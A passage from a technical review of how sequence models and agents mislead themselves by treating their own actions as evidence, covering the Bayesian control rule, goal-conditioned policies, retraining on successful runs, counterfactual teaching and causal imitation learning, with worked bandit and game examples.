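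In Thompson's problem, the expert for each θ is a doctor who knows which drug is better and always prescribes it. Nobody running the trial would take a patient's assignment to drug A as evidence that A works, so it is less important to state the intervention explicitly here than it was for the model in the clinic.

Ortega and Braun also let θ stand for the causal graph itself. One example is a device with a green and a red bulb, each with its own switch. Either the green bulb controls the red one or the red controls the green, with equal probability. Each bulb is on half the time, and the two match 75% of the time. An observer who sees both bulbs lit learns nothing about which controls which. But if the observer switches on the green bulb and then sees the red one lit, the probability that green controls red rises to 0.60, because the red bulb had a 0.75 probability of being lit if green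 controls red and 0.50 otherwise. In simulations of repeated trials, the rule identified the right graph with high confidence.

### The argument from relative entropy

Thompson proposed the procedure as a practical heuristic. Ortega and Braun derived it from a principle of data compression. An efficient code uses short codewords for common symbols. A code designed for the wrong probabilities produces longer messages, and relative entropy is the average number of extra bits per symbol. If the right expert takes action a with probability P(a | θ) and the agent takes it with probability R(a), the relative entropy is

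D = Σ P(a | θ) log₂ [P(a | θ) / R(a)], summed over the actions.

The relative entropy is zero if the agent behaves exactly like the expert, and it grows as their behaviour diverges. The aim is to find the single agent with the lowest relative entropy from the right expert, averaged over the prior for θ and summed over all rounds. The full criterion also includes the agent's predictions of what it will observe.

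On the first pull in the five-armed bandit, an agent that picks an arm at random has a relative entropy of 0.55 bits from the expert, whichever arm is best. An agent that copies the expert for arm 1 has a relative entropy of zero if arm 1 is best and 1.29 bits otherwise, which averages 1.03 bits. Picking at random gives the lowest possible average because it exactly matches the average of the five experts' behaviour.

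In later rounds the solution is again an average of the experts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Ortega and Braun first weighted the possible histories as if the right expert had produced them. The resulting agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about which expert is right. When they instead treated past actions as interventions in the criterion, the unique solution was the Bayesian control rule.

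The criterion already treats the model's actions as interventions, so the derivation does not prove that a model should treat them that way. The reason for doing so is still the causal one, that θ did not influence the model's choice. The derivation shows that, once actions count as interventions, mixing the experts in this way is the closest possible imitation of the right expert.

A model that imitates an expert closely may not earn a high reward. In the bandit, the expert pulls a wrong arm 40% of the time and wins on 55% of pulls. A model that follows the rule learns to do the same, so its win rate approaches 55% even after it has effectively identified the best arm. Always pulling the best arm would win 75% of the time, but to reach that rate, the designer has to give the model experts who always pull the best arm.

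### When the rule converges

In the five-armed bandit, the rule is certain to find the best arm eventually. The model has at least a 10% chance of pulling each arm in every round. Whenever it pulls either the best arm or a given rival, the result favours the best arm over that rival with probability 0.75 and the rival with probability 0.25. The two results are equally strong evidence, so the evidence for the best arm keeps growing.

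Convergence is not guaranteed in general. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule*, prove it when θ has finitely many possible values, one of which describes the environment correctly. They also assume boundedness and consistency.

Boundedness limits the effect of chance by requiring the evidence for the true θ over any rival to stay within a fixed distance of its expected value, whichever experts the model has been imitating and in whatever order. Roughly, this means the model must be able to recover from early mistakes.

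Read literally, this condition excludes even the five-armed bandit. The random fluctuations in the evidence grow with the square root of the number of pulls, so they eventually exceed any fixed limit. The model still converges because the expected evidence grows faster, in proportion to the number of pulls. Boundedness is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary, and Ortega and Braun acknowledged in 2013 that the condition would have to be weaker for the proof to cover most real problems.

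The consistency condition concerns values of θ that the model might never be able to tell apart. Suppose a delivery company has two theories about a city's traffic that disagree only about the south, and both recommend routes that stay in the north. No delivery will ever show which theory is right. This is harmless if both recommend the same route, but otherwise the company may switch between the routes forever. Consistency requires that if two values of θ make the same predictions in every situation the true expert's behaviour leads to, their experts end up behaving the same way.

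The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. The model's behaviour approaches the right expert's in the long run, but this could take a very long time.

### Exploring too slowly

A Bayes-optimal controller is the natural benchmark for the Bayesian control rule. It plans its whole sequence of actions to maximise expected reward, allowing for what it would learn along the way, so it may take an action that looks poor now because the result will improve its later choices. The Bayesian control rule never chooses an action for its information, and learns only from the results of the actions it takes while imitating the experts.

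In an ordinary bandit, this does little harm. Ortega and Braun tested the rule on machines with ten arms and unknown payout rates, in 1,000 games of 1,000 pulls each. The expert for each set of rates always pulled the arm with the highest rate. They compared the rule with Gittins indices, which score each arm and give optimal play when later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. The Gittins player did significantly better early on, but the two ended at essentially the same level. Calculating the indices took several hours, while the rule needed no preparation. A third player, which mostly pulled the arm that had done best so far and occasionally tried another at random, levelled off at pulling the best arm about 60% of the time.

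Ortega and Braun also constructed a problem in which the loss is very large. An agent can press one of two buttons, A or B. In one environment, it receives a reward only after pressing A k times in a row, and a single press of B sends it back to the start. The other environment is the same with the buttons exchanged. Both environments are equally likely, and the agent sees no sign of progress before the reward.

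A Bayes-optimal controller presses A k times, which is enough to determine which environment it is in. If the reward comes, it is in the first environment, and otherwise it is in the second.

An agent that follows the Bayesian control rule starts by drawing one of the environments at random and pressing its button. It sees no reward, as expected in either environment, so its beliefs remain at 1/2 and it draws again. In effect, it tosses a coin for every press, and it learns nothing until it has pressed the same button k times in a row. That takes 2ᵏ − 1 presses on average. For k = 10, that is 1,023 presses, compared with 10 for the optimal controller. For k = 20, it is more than a million.

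This agent infers correctly. Its beliefs stay at 1/2 because it has seen nothing that favours either environment. But it keeps abandoning experiments before they can produce a result. A self-deluded agent would be more persistent, since its first press of A would convince it that A was the right button. It would reach the reward in k presses half the time, but otherwise it would be unable to explain the missing reward because it would be certain of something false.

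As a remedy, Ortega and Braun suggest that the agent draw a value of θ and keep it for several rounds before drawing again. This makes the agent persistent without the false belief. If it keeps each draw for k rounds, it presses one button k times and identifies the environment as quickly as the optimal controller does.

The remedy depends on choosing a suitable number of rounds, and Ortega and Braun warn that it can fail if the environment changes. In their example, the number of consecutive presses required at step t is 10√t. An agent that presses the right button from the start meets this requirement at step 100. An agent that draws a new θ at every step will most likely never meet it, because the requirement grows faster than the streaks it gets by chance. Keeping each draw for a few rounds helps only if those rounds are enough to meet the growing requirement.

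The rule can also be suboptimal when there is nothing left to explore. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and the model believes with probability 0.7 that it has two heads. The model wins $1 if it correctly predicts the next toss, and then the game ends. Predicting heads would win $0.70 on average. A model that follows the rule predicts heads 70% of the time and tails 30%, so it wins an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = $0.58.

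Ortega and Braun defend their approach by arguing that optimal planning usually takes too much computation. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. With five arms and two outcomes, there are already 10²⁰ after 20 rounds. Some problems, including bandits, have shortcuts, but many do not. Where nobody can compute the best plan, drawing a θ and acting on it is a reasonable substitute.

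The method of updating beliefs can be separated from the method of choosing actions. A Bayes-optimal controller that acts without knowing θ also has to leave the expert's action probabilities out of its posterior, or it would plan from false beliefs. A designer can therefore keep the fourth step of the rule and replace the first two with a longer holding period, a planning algorithm or deliberate experiments. Treating actions as interventions corrects the model's inferences from its experience, but the model may still need a better way to choose what to try next.

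## Asking a model for the actions that lead to a wanted result

A model that follows the Bayesian control rule copies the experts' mistakes along with their good choices. Goal-conditioning is a way to get better actions from imperfect records. The designer labels every recorded run with its result and trains a model to predict each action from the situation and the label. To choose an action, the designer gives the model the label of a good result, as if it had already happened, and uses the action the model predicts.

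Write R = 1 for a run that succeeds and R = 0 for one that fails. A policy π gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. If π describes the players in the records, Bayes' rule gives the model's answer:

P(a | s, R = 1) = π(a | s) × P(R = 1 | s, a) / P(R = 1 | s)

The model starts from the players' habits and shifts them towards actions that were more often followed by success.

The best-known system of this kind is the Decision Transformer of 2021. Its label is the return, the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the run. In the procedure described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the user names a target return, the model predicts an action and carries it out, and the program subtracts the resulting reward from the target before the model predicts the next action. Such policies are called return-conditioned.

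### Asking for luck

Ortega and colleagues note in passing that goal-conditioning can cause self-delusion. Choosing the goal is an action, so a model that conditions on that choice gets false information about θ.

An example from *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) shows this mistake. One action always returns 10. The other is a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Let θ be whether the gamble would pay this time. If the user asks for 100, the only matching records are of gambles that paid, so the model gambles. The request also raises the model's probability that the gamble will pay from 0.01 to 1, although the actual odds haven't changed. The model therefore earns 1 on average instead of 10.

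A more modest request can fail too. In *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022), recorded players choose equally often between a safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. If the user asks for a return of 1, the matching records are all of the safe runs and half of the runs with this gamble. The model therefore gambles one time in three, and its average is

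2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The calculation excludes the runs in which the same gamble lost, because they have a different label, and more data would not change this.

If the same action always has the same result, there is no luck to mistake for skill. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) proves that return-conditioning is close to optimal if the environment is nearly deterministic, the target is the right one, and the records reach that target often enough. It also shows that in a random environment there may be no target that works. Suppose players take a good action 10% of the time, and it succeeds 90% of the time. The other 90% of the time they take a bad action, which succeeds 10% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the successes (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so a model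 conditioned on success picks each one half the time. It succeeds on 50% of runs, compared with 18% for the players and 90% for always taking the good action.

### Taking the luck out of the label

Paster and colleagues prove that a goal-conditioned model can reliably achieve a result only if knowing the result would not help predict how the environment responds to the actions. A single run's return usually fails this test, but an average return can pass it. Their method, ESPER, sorts the runs into groups so that a run's group is unrelated to its luck, then labels each run with its group's average return. In the gambling game, a group might contain all the runs with the same action. The average for gambling then includes the losses, so a request for a return of 1 leads to the safe action.

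ESPER averaged the full 1.0 on this game, while the Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 with its best target. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER won 81% of games and the Decision Transformer won 57%. But ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

Yang and colleagues replace the return with a learned summary of the rest of the run. Training removes any information about rewards and next states from the summary, beyond what the history and the action already give. The program then picks the summary with the highest estimated average return. This method also beat the Decision Transformer in highly random environments.

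Despite these corrections, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes imitating lucky runs as a fundamental limitation of the approach. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) proposes a further correction that uses estimates of each action's value.

Success conditioning is now common in the later training of language models, where developers sample many answers, keep the ones that pass a check and train on those. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that if the label records exactly the success we care about, one exact step of this kind never lowers the success rate. The harm comes from labels that stand in for the real aim, such as "a return above 0.9". In Russo's example, 99 slot machines average 0.5 but mostly pay close to 0 or close to 1, and one machine reliably pays about 0.9. Raising the threshold at first helps to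 single out the reliable machine, but beyond a certain point it favours the volatile ones, and the new policy does worse than choosing at random.

Russo also describes a label without this fault. The returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each run is labelled a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the example with returns of 10 and 100, the safe action then counts as a success 10% of the time and the gamble 1% of the time. If players had chosen each action equally often, a model asked for success would choose the safe action 10 times out of 11.

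### The model's own future moves

Even with the right label, a goal-conditioned model can choose a bad action because it wrongly predicts its own later actions. Douglas and colleagues show this with a card game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Opening with a heart wins half the time, whatever the later cards are, and any other sequence loses. The records come from players who choose every card at random.

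Opens with a diamond and wins: 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8
Opens with a heart and wins: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4
P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

Two in three winners opened with the heart, the safe card, so a model asked for actions that lead to a win also opens with it two times in three. When the model opens with a diamond instead, it wins every time, because every winner who opened with a diamond went on to play two more, and the model does too. The model usually avoids this better opening because random players who open with a diamond usually don't play two more.

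The model's prediction is correct for the players in the records, who win only a quarter of the time after a diamond, but wrong for the model itself. The hidden variable here is the policy that will choose the remaining cards, whereas in self-delusion it was a fact about the past. The model chooses its action as if an average recorded player would choose the remaining cards, when the goal-conditioned model will choose them. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence.

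A few good players in the records may not be enough to correct this. Suppose 10% of the players always play three diamonds and the rest play at random. The probability that a winner opens with a diamond is then 0.2125 / 0.4375, or 49%, so the model still gives the heart a slightly higher probability.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues had found a similar problem in a game with no randomness apart from the players' choices. After the better opening, each good move earns one point, but players make it only 10% of the time. After the worse opening, a good move earns half a point and players make it half the time. Scoring three points takes three good moves after the better opening (probability 0.1³ = 0.001) and six after the worse one (0.5⁶ = 0.016). A model asked for three points picks the worse opening 94% of the time. Asking for a score that only the better opening can reach would solve this,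 but in a game of 20 moves, at most one in ten billion recorded runs reaches such a score.

### Retraining on successful runs

The remedy that Douglas and colleagues study is to let the model play, keep the runs that succeed, and train on them. They write this as an operator G, which turns one policy into another:

G(π)(a | s) = P(a | s, R = 1) when π chooses the actions

Applying G to the random players gives the model that opens with a diamond one time in three. Applying it again uses this model's own games. A diamond opening now wins every time, so

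P(diamond first | win) = (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2

| Applications of G | Opens with a diamond | Wins after a diamond | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1 | 9/10 |

The first application makes the opening worse, although it raises the win rate by perfecting the later moves. After that, the odds of opening with a diamond double with each application, because a diamond wins twice as often as a heart. After ten applications, the model opens with a diamond 99.6% of the time.

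Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating G leads to an optimal policy under these assumptions. The game has a fixed number of steps, a fixed starting point, and finitely many situations and actions. The reward is binary and comes only at the end. The policy sees the current situation, and what happens next depends only on that situation and the action. The original policy has full support, meaning it gives every action in every situation a probability above zero.

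For a single choice the proof is short. Each application multiplies an action's probability by its success rate and rescales, so after k applications

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) × P(R = 1 | a)ᵏ

and the actions with the highest success rate take over. With the good action that players took only 10% of the time, the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99. In longer games the last choice improves first. The success rates of earlier actions then come to reflect good play afterwards, and the earlier choices improve in turn.

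Full support matters because G can only reweight actions that the policy already takes. If every recorded player had opened with a heart, the model would never learn to open with anything else. Douglas and colleagues measure incoherence as the relative entropy between G(π) and π, summed over all situations, which is zero whenever conditioning on success no longer changes the policy. A model that always opens with a heart therefore has zero incoherence, even though it wins only half its games.

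*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves convergence more generally, for games without a fixed length and for rewards of any size at any step. The method converges to the best policy among those that use only actions the original policy took. Success has to be possible from every situation at the start, though a designer can treat hopeless situations as the end of the game. Brun and Sun note that a 2022 proof had already established convergence for an older algorithm with the same update, but not how many rounds it needs.

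Repeated retraining may need a great many rounds. In Russo's example, two slot machines pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and one round of retraining raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. The odds of choosing the better machine grow by only 2% a round, so the probability of choosing it takes 230 rounds to reach 99%. For long games, Brun and Sun can guarantee only a rate that may be extremely slow. Standard planning methods need far fewer rounds, but they switch abruptly to a single action in each situation. Brun and Sun consider gradual change an advantage when learning from samples, because the policy keeps trying the alternatives.

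Retraining does not fix a bad label. In the example with returns of 10 and 100, every run that returned 100 was a gamble, so a model that keeps retraining on those runs will keep gambling.

This method can also fail when one model is used for several goals. A common shortcut relabels each run with the goal it happened to reach, so that no run is wasted. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) show that this averages the policies for all the goals, then shifts the average towards success at each one. If the goals require different actions in the same situation, the averaging can do more harm than the shift corrects. In their example with two goals, one round lowers the reward by about 13%, and they prove that in some problems the policy gets worse with every round. The problem disappears when the only goal is to maximise reward, because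 there are no separate policies to average.

### The tic-tac-toe experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining as a remedy for incoherence, using tic-tac-toe, and for self-delusion, using a simulated padlock. For tic-tac-toe, they trained a small transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games, each labelled with its winner. They then asked the model for a win and had it play 10,000 games against an opponent that moved at random. They trained it further on those games and repeated the process once. A win scored 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. The scores below are averages over four repetitions.

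| | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model played better after retraining, and most of the gain came in the first round. It improved even when moving second, though it had moved first in every game used for retraining. When it wasn't asked for a win, its score moving first also rose, from 0.57 to 0.77, but its score moving second fell from 0.33 to 0.32.

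Incoherence fell after the first round and rose again after the second. For games in which the model moved first, it ended slightly higher than it began. This is consistent with the theorem, which only guarantees that incoherence vanishes in the limit. Even in the card game, the opening's share of the incoherence rises from 0.082 to 0.085 bits after the first application of G, before it starts to fall. But because incoherence did not keep falling in the experiment, the higher scores are poor evidence that retraining works by reducing it. Training on 10,000 games the model played to win could have improved its play in other ways, and the experiment had no comparison group trained on equally good games by another player.

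## Training a sequence model to treat its actions as interventions

The Bayesian control rule uses separate probabilities for θ, the expert's choices and the world's responses, so it can leave the expert's choices out of the posterior. A neural network trained on records of past play does not separate them. It maps a history to probabilities for the next symbol and has no setting that turns P(next | action) into P(next | do(action)). Ortega and colleagues therefore build the distinction into training, with one teaching signal for observations and another for actions.

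### Factual and counterfactual teaching

The scheme requires a supply of tasks that differ in θ, an expert who knows θ in each task, and a network with a memory of the history so far. On the five-armed bandit, a training game goes as follows:

1. The program draws θ, the number of the best arm, and shows it to the expert but not to the network.
2. The network gives each arm a probability of being the expert's next choice.
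3. The network draws an arm from those probabilities and pulls it. This pull enters its memory.
4. The expert says which arm they would have pulled at that point. The network's loss is −log of the probability it had given to that arm. The program then discards the expert's answer, which never enters the network's memory.
5. The network predicts whether its own pull will pay. The machine responds, and the loss is −log of the probability the network had given to the actual result.
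6. The result enters the memory, and the game continues from step 2.

Ortega and colleagues call step 5 factual teaching because it uses ordinary prediction error, which compares a prediction with what happened. They call step 4 counterfactual teaching. It penalizes the network only for giving a low probability to the arm the expert would have pulled, regardless of which arm the network pulled.

Training changes the network's weights along the gradient, the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The gradient must not pass through the sampled pull in step 3, because training could then reduce later losses by steering the network towards pulls that make the expert easier to predict. Random sampling often blocks the gradient anyway, and where it does not, the programmer blocks it explicitly.

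After training, the weights stay fixed. The network adapts to a new machine only through its memory of pulls and results.

### Why the labels give the right probabilities

The network minimises its loss when its probabilities match how often the expert gives each answer after each history. If the network opens 1,000 training games by pulling arm 3, that arm is the best one in about 200 of them, because the network has no access to θ when it chooses. In 1,000 recorded games where the expert opened with arm 3, that arm is the best one in about 600.

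| | Network pulled arm 3 | Expert pulled arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Games with no reward | 650 | 450 |
| Arm 3 is best, among unrewarded games | 50 | 150 |
| Expert chooses arm 3 next, among unrewarded games | 90 | 120 |
| Share | 14% | 27% |

Both columns have the same history, an unrewarded pull of arm 3. Counterfactual teaching trains the network towards 14%, the probability calculated earlier by intervening. Training on the expert's records leads to 27%, the probability from conditioning.

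The general proof uses the same counting. Write N for the network's own action probabilities and h for the history before each round. A training game with a particular θ and a particular sequence of pulls and results occurs with probability

P(θ) × Π N(aₜ | h) × Π P(oₜ | θ, aₜ, h)

where Π means a product over the rounds. N does not depend on θ, so it cancels when we rescale to get the posterior. The expert's answers then average to

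P(next action | do(past actions), observations).

The same argument shows that factual teaching gives the right probability for each result, with every pull so far treated as an intervention.

Poor play early in training doesn't distort these targets, because the network's choice of actions affects only how often each history occurs. But the network gets no labels for histories it never produces. The proof also assumes that the network can represent the right probabilities, so the result is approximate in practice.

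A network trained only in this way makes wrong predictions when it observes an expert. After seeing the expert pull arm 3 without reward, it should assign a 27% probability to the expert pulling arm 3 again, but it assigns 14%. To handle both acting and observing, the network has to treat a symbol it observes and the same symbol it produces as different symbols. With three binary symbols, this raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64, and each needs the right kind of teaching. The problem is unavoidable in a conversation, where either party can produce any word.

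### The resemblance to DAgger

DAgger (dataset aggregation), an imitation-learning algorithm from 2011, also lets the learner act and collects expert labels for the situations it reaches. It does this to correct for unfamiliar situations. For example, a model that copies careful drivers makes small steering errors and ends up near the kerb, where the drivers never went. The records contain no examples of how to get back, so the expert has to supply them.

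A learner that predicted the expert perfectly would gain little from DAgger in such a case. But perfect prediction does not help when θ is hidden. The 27% in the table exactly predicts the expert in the records, but it is still the wrong probability for the network to use after its own pull.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) note that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to FORWARD, an expert-labelling algorithm from 2010, when both use the logarithmic loss. They regard missing information as another cause of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Vuorio and colleagues call missing information and distribution shift qualitatively different problems.

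The bandit example illustrates both views. Every sequence of pulls and results can occur in the expert's records, so no history is unfamiliar. But some combinations of a history and a value of θ can be much more common in the network's games than in the expert's. For example, the network often pulls arm 3 when arm 1 is best, which the expert seldom does. Because the network doesn't observe θ, training it on more of the expert's games cannot correct for this difference.

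### Why recorded demonstrations are not enough

Suppose we try counterfactual teaching with a file of recorded games and no expert to consult. In one record, the expert's first pull was arm 1. The program can calculate the network's loss on that pull, but then the network samples arm 4. The record does not show what reward arm 4 would have given, or what the expert would have done next.

Switching to a record that begins with arm 4 does not work, because the continuation must come from a game with the same θ as the original. The expert chose arm 4 in the new record, so arm 4 is the best arm there with probability 0.6. For a pull the network chose blindly, that probability should be 0.2 on average. Splicing records together therefore brings back the delusion. Even a larger file containing every possible sequence would not help, because the sequences would still be paired with values of θ in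 the wrong proportions.

In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from demonstrations alone an open problem and said it would need assumptions about the hidden variable. Vuorio and colleagues prove that one strong set of assumptions is enough. They assume that there are infinitely many records of infinite length, and that within each record θ stays fixed and every action occurs infinitely often in every situation.

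Each record then reveals its θ. For example, a record of 10,000 pulls by the 60% expert contains about 6,000 pulls of the best arm and about 1,000 of each other arm, which is enough to distinguish a payout rate of 75% from one of 25%. A program can use each record as a model of one possible machine. It weights the records by how well they explain the results of the program's own pulls, and ignores the probability that the expert would have made those pulls.

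This would fail if each record covered only a few pulls, no matter how many records there were. It would also fail if the records came from an expert who always pulled the best arm, since they would contain no payoffs from the other arms.

### Imitators that lack the expert's information

Engineers noticed the symptoms of self-delusion before they had this explanation for it. Swamy and colleagues collect reports, going back to 2006, of what they call latching, in which driving models repeated their previous steering, braking or acceleration once they had access to their past actions.

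They studied it in a five-armed bandit, varying how often the expert chose the right arm and how often the feedback was correct. Each setting had 100 trials of 2,000 pulls. A learner that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. A learner that conditioned on its pulls went from success to failure with a slight change in either error rate. Where it failed, it kept pulling the arm it had tried first, which was the right one in a fifth of the trials.

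The sudden change comes when one piece of feedback becomes stronger evidence than the expert's choice of an arm. For the 60% expert, that choice has a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1. Feedback that is right 85% of the time has a ratio of 5.7 to 1, so a false belief can last, but at 87% the ratio is 6.7 to 1 and the belief fades.

Swamy and colleagues also tested simulated running robots that had to match a target speed known only to the expert. Giving the learner the last five steps of history made plain cloning of the records worse on average, but caused no such sharp decline with DAgger. There were only four runs per method, but the result agrees with their theory that a learner that trains on its own behaviour can recover from its early mistakes in the long run. For a learner trained only on records, the guaranteed limit on lost performance is the sum of all its mistakes, and they prove that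 in some problems the learner does lose that much.

An expert on call is not the only way to get such a guarantee. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar one for methods that interact with the environment and try to match the expert's rewards. Vuorio and colleagues use the environment differently:

1. The learner explores without seeing θ, and trains an inference network to estimate θ from the environment's responses.
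2. It runs the inference network on the expert's stored records.
3. It learns to copy the expert's action given the estimated θ.

The explorer's actions do not depend on θ, so the inference network cannot learn to use actions as evidence of it. Vuorio and colleagues tested their method on a lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a runner with an unknown target speed and a four-legged robot with an unknown goal. The method matched DAgger on two tasks and came close on the third. GAIL, which trains the learner to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the expert's, beat plain cloning only on the lander. All the methods had unlimited expert data, so the results do not show how much each would need.

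Causal imitation learning uses a known causal graph to decide which observations the imitator can safely rely on. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulate an ant-like robot in a windy maze. The expert sees which way the robot is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In the records, the compass reading is correlated with the expert's turns, but that correlation becomes misleading when the pattern of winds changes.

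In the medium maze, four methods that left out the compass reached the goal in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 88% for the expert. The same four methods never reached it when they included the compass. In the large maze, the methods without the compass reached the goal in 7% to 59% of runs, so choosing the right observations was necessary but not sufficient.

Under the original winds, the versions with the compass did about as well in training as those without it, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem. This mistake is related to self-delusion, but the misleading evidence is a sensor reading instead of the model's own action. The remedy depends on someone having drawn the right graph.

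*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) returns to fixed records and allows for both hidden variables that the expert observes and hidden variables that the expert does not. In its example, an airline's staff set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that the data omit. The recorded prices also reflect operating costs that the staff did not know at the time. The imitator should learn the staff's rule without treating the cost fluctuations as part of it.

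Their method relies on an instrumental variable, which is related to the input but not to the noise. They use the history up to k steps ago, assuming that costs from then are unrelated to current costs. The method also requires that the noise simply add to the expert's action and that the designer know k or an upper limit on it. In simulated ticket pricing and three robot tasks, the method outperformed the alternatives. With k = 20 in the ticket example, it did only slightly better than a method that ignored the staff's private knowledge.

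Even so, this method does not remove self-delusion in general. Its target policy averages over what the expert knew, given a history that includes the expert's past actions. When the policy is used, the past actions in the history are the imitator's own. Shao and colleagues prove a guarantee with an error term for the expert's hidden knowledge, and this term is small only if the history nearly reveals that knowledge.

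### Teachers that know the answer

An expert with access to θ is easy to obtain if the designer can build one. In robotics, a program in a simulator can read the full state and label the situations that a robot with a partial view reaches. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) uses this method to train a robot to retrieve objects from clutter.

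A similar scheme has become common in training language models. In on-policy self-distillation, as *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) describes it, one model acts as both student and teacher. The student sees a problem and writes an answer. The teacher also sees extra information, typically a verified solution, and gives probabilities for the next word at every point in the student's text. The loss, given in *VASPO* (2026), measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and no gradient passes through the teacher. As in counterfactual teaching, the learner produces the history and an informed teacher labels it, but the usual aim is better reasoning.

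Correct labels of this kind may teach the student nothing useful. In an example from *PAST* (2026), the task is to write a string of identical binary digits, and the student picks each digit at random with equal probability. The teacher sees the student's finished string and labels every position with its last digit, so a string written by the teacher always succeeds. But the student's earlier digits give no information about the last one, so the labels at each position average 50% for each digit. The student already uses those probabilities, so training changes nothing. With ten digits, it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts.

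Plain cloning would work perfectly here. The teacher's own strings are all constant, so a student that copied them would choose its first digit at random and then repeat it. It would treat that digit as evidence of what an informed teacher knew, but this would do no harm because either constant string succeeds. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that does train the student on the teacher's text. Counterfactual teaching gives the right average of the expert's choices over θ, but this average can be a poor policy if the student never learns θ. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, therefore considers extra information safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives.

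### Building causal structure into the model

A designer could also build the do-operator into the network. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested whether this helps a model predict the effects of actions in seven simulated systems with 10 or 20 variables. An action sets a variable, and the effects spread to others over the following steps. A planner simulates six possible actions and rejects any that it predicts will push a safety variable past its limit.

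The structured model has a small network for each variable and learns which other variables influence it. If an action sets a variable, the model skips that variable's network. Madapathi scored safety violations on a scale where 0 is the result for a planner that knows the true system and 1 is the result for a planner that assumes actions have no effect.

| | Structured model | Best unstructured model |
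|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, action sets one | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, action sets two | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, action sets one | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, since the structured model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs. The clearest gain was for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. The results for 20 variables come from only two systems.

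The explicit do-operator contributed little. When the small networks had to learn from data what setting a variable does, the score in the first row changed only from 0.25 to 0.26. Applying the structure to the right variables mattered much more. When the model had to learn its own hidden factors in place of the observed variables, it scored 0.68 with 10 variables and 0.90 with 20, worse than the unstructured models.

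Madapathi also withdrew an earlier version's claim that causal structure made violations 36 times rarer. The model in that version had learned a graph with no arrows. The task had tested only whether a model predicted that a variable set to a value would take that value, including values outside the training range.

These experiments do not test a remedy for self-delusion. The training actions were random and the models observed every variable with a little noise, so there was no confounder for an intervention to remove. The advantage came from combining mechanisms the model had learned separately.

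### Retraining on the model's own runs

Douglas and colleagues show that a model can correct its predictions of outcomes without an expert. The model acts, the program records what happens, and the model trains on the new records as ordinary data. In the prize-or-frog problem, half of the new records contain a frog, as they would if an expert were guessing, so the model learns to predict the prize with probability 1/2.

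Each run needs a freshly drawn θ and a real outcome. The new training data must also exclude the old records, or at least label them. In an unlabelled, equal mixture of the two, three quarters of the boxes would contain a prize, so a model trained on it would predict 3/4.

This corrects what the model expects to happen, but not necessarily what it does. If a model repeatedly pulls a bad arm, training it on its own records to predict the next pull reinforces the habit. To improve the model's choices, the designer has to either favour successful runs in training or give the corrected predictions to a planner. Douglas and colleagues prove that a version of the first approach, applied through retraining, converges to an optimal policy.

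The experiment uses a simulated padlock with 15 two-way switches. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn until they match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game and the last five are random. The experts know the whole code, so they need at most 15 flips. A small transformer trained on their games can learn the ten fixed digits but not the five random ones. After it has flipped some of the last five switches, it predicts that the lock will open, because an expert would have flipped only the wrong ones.

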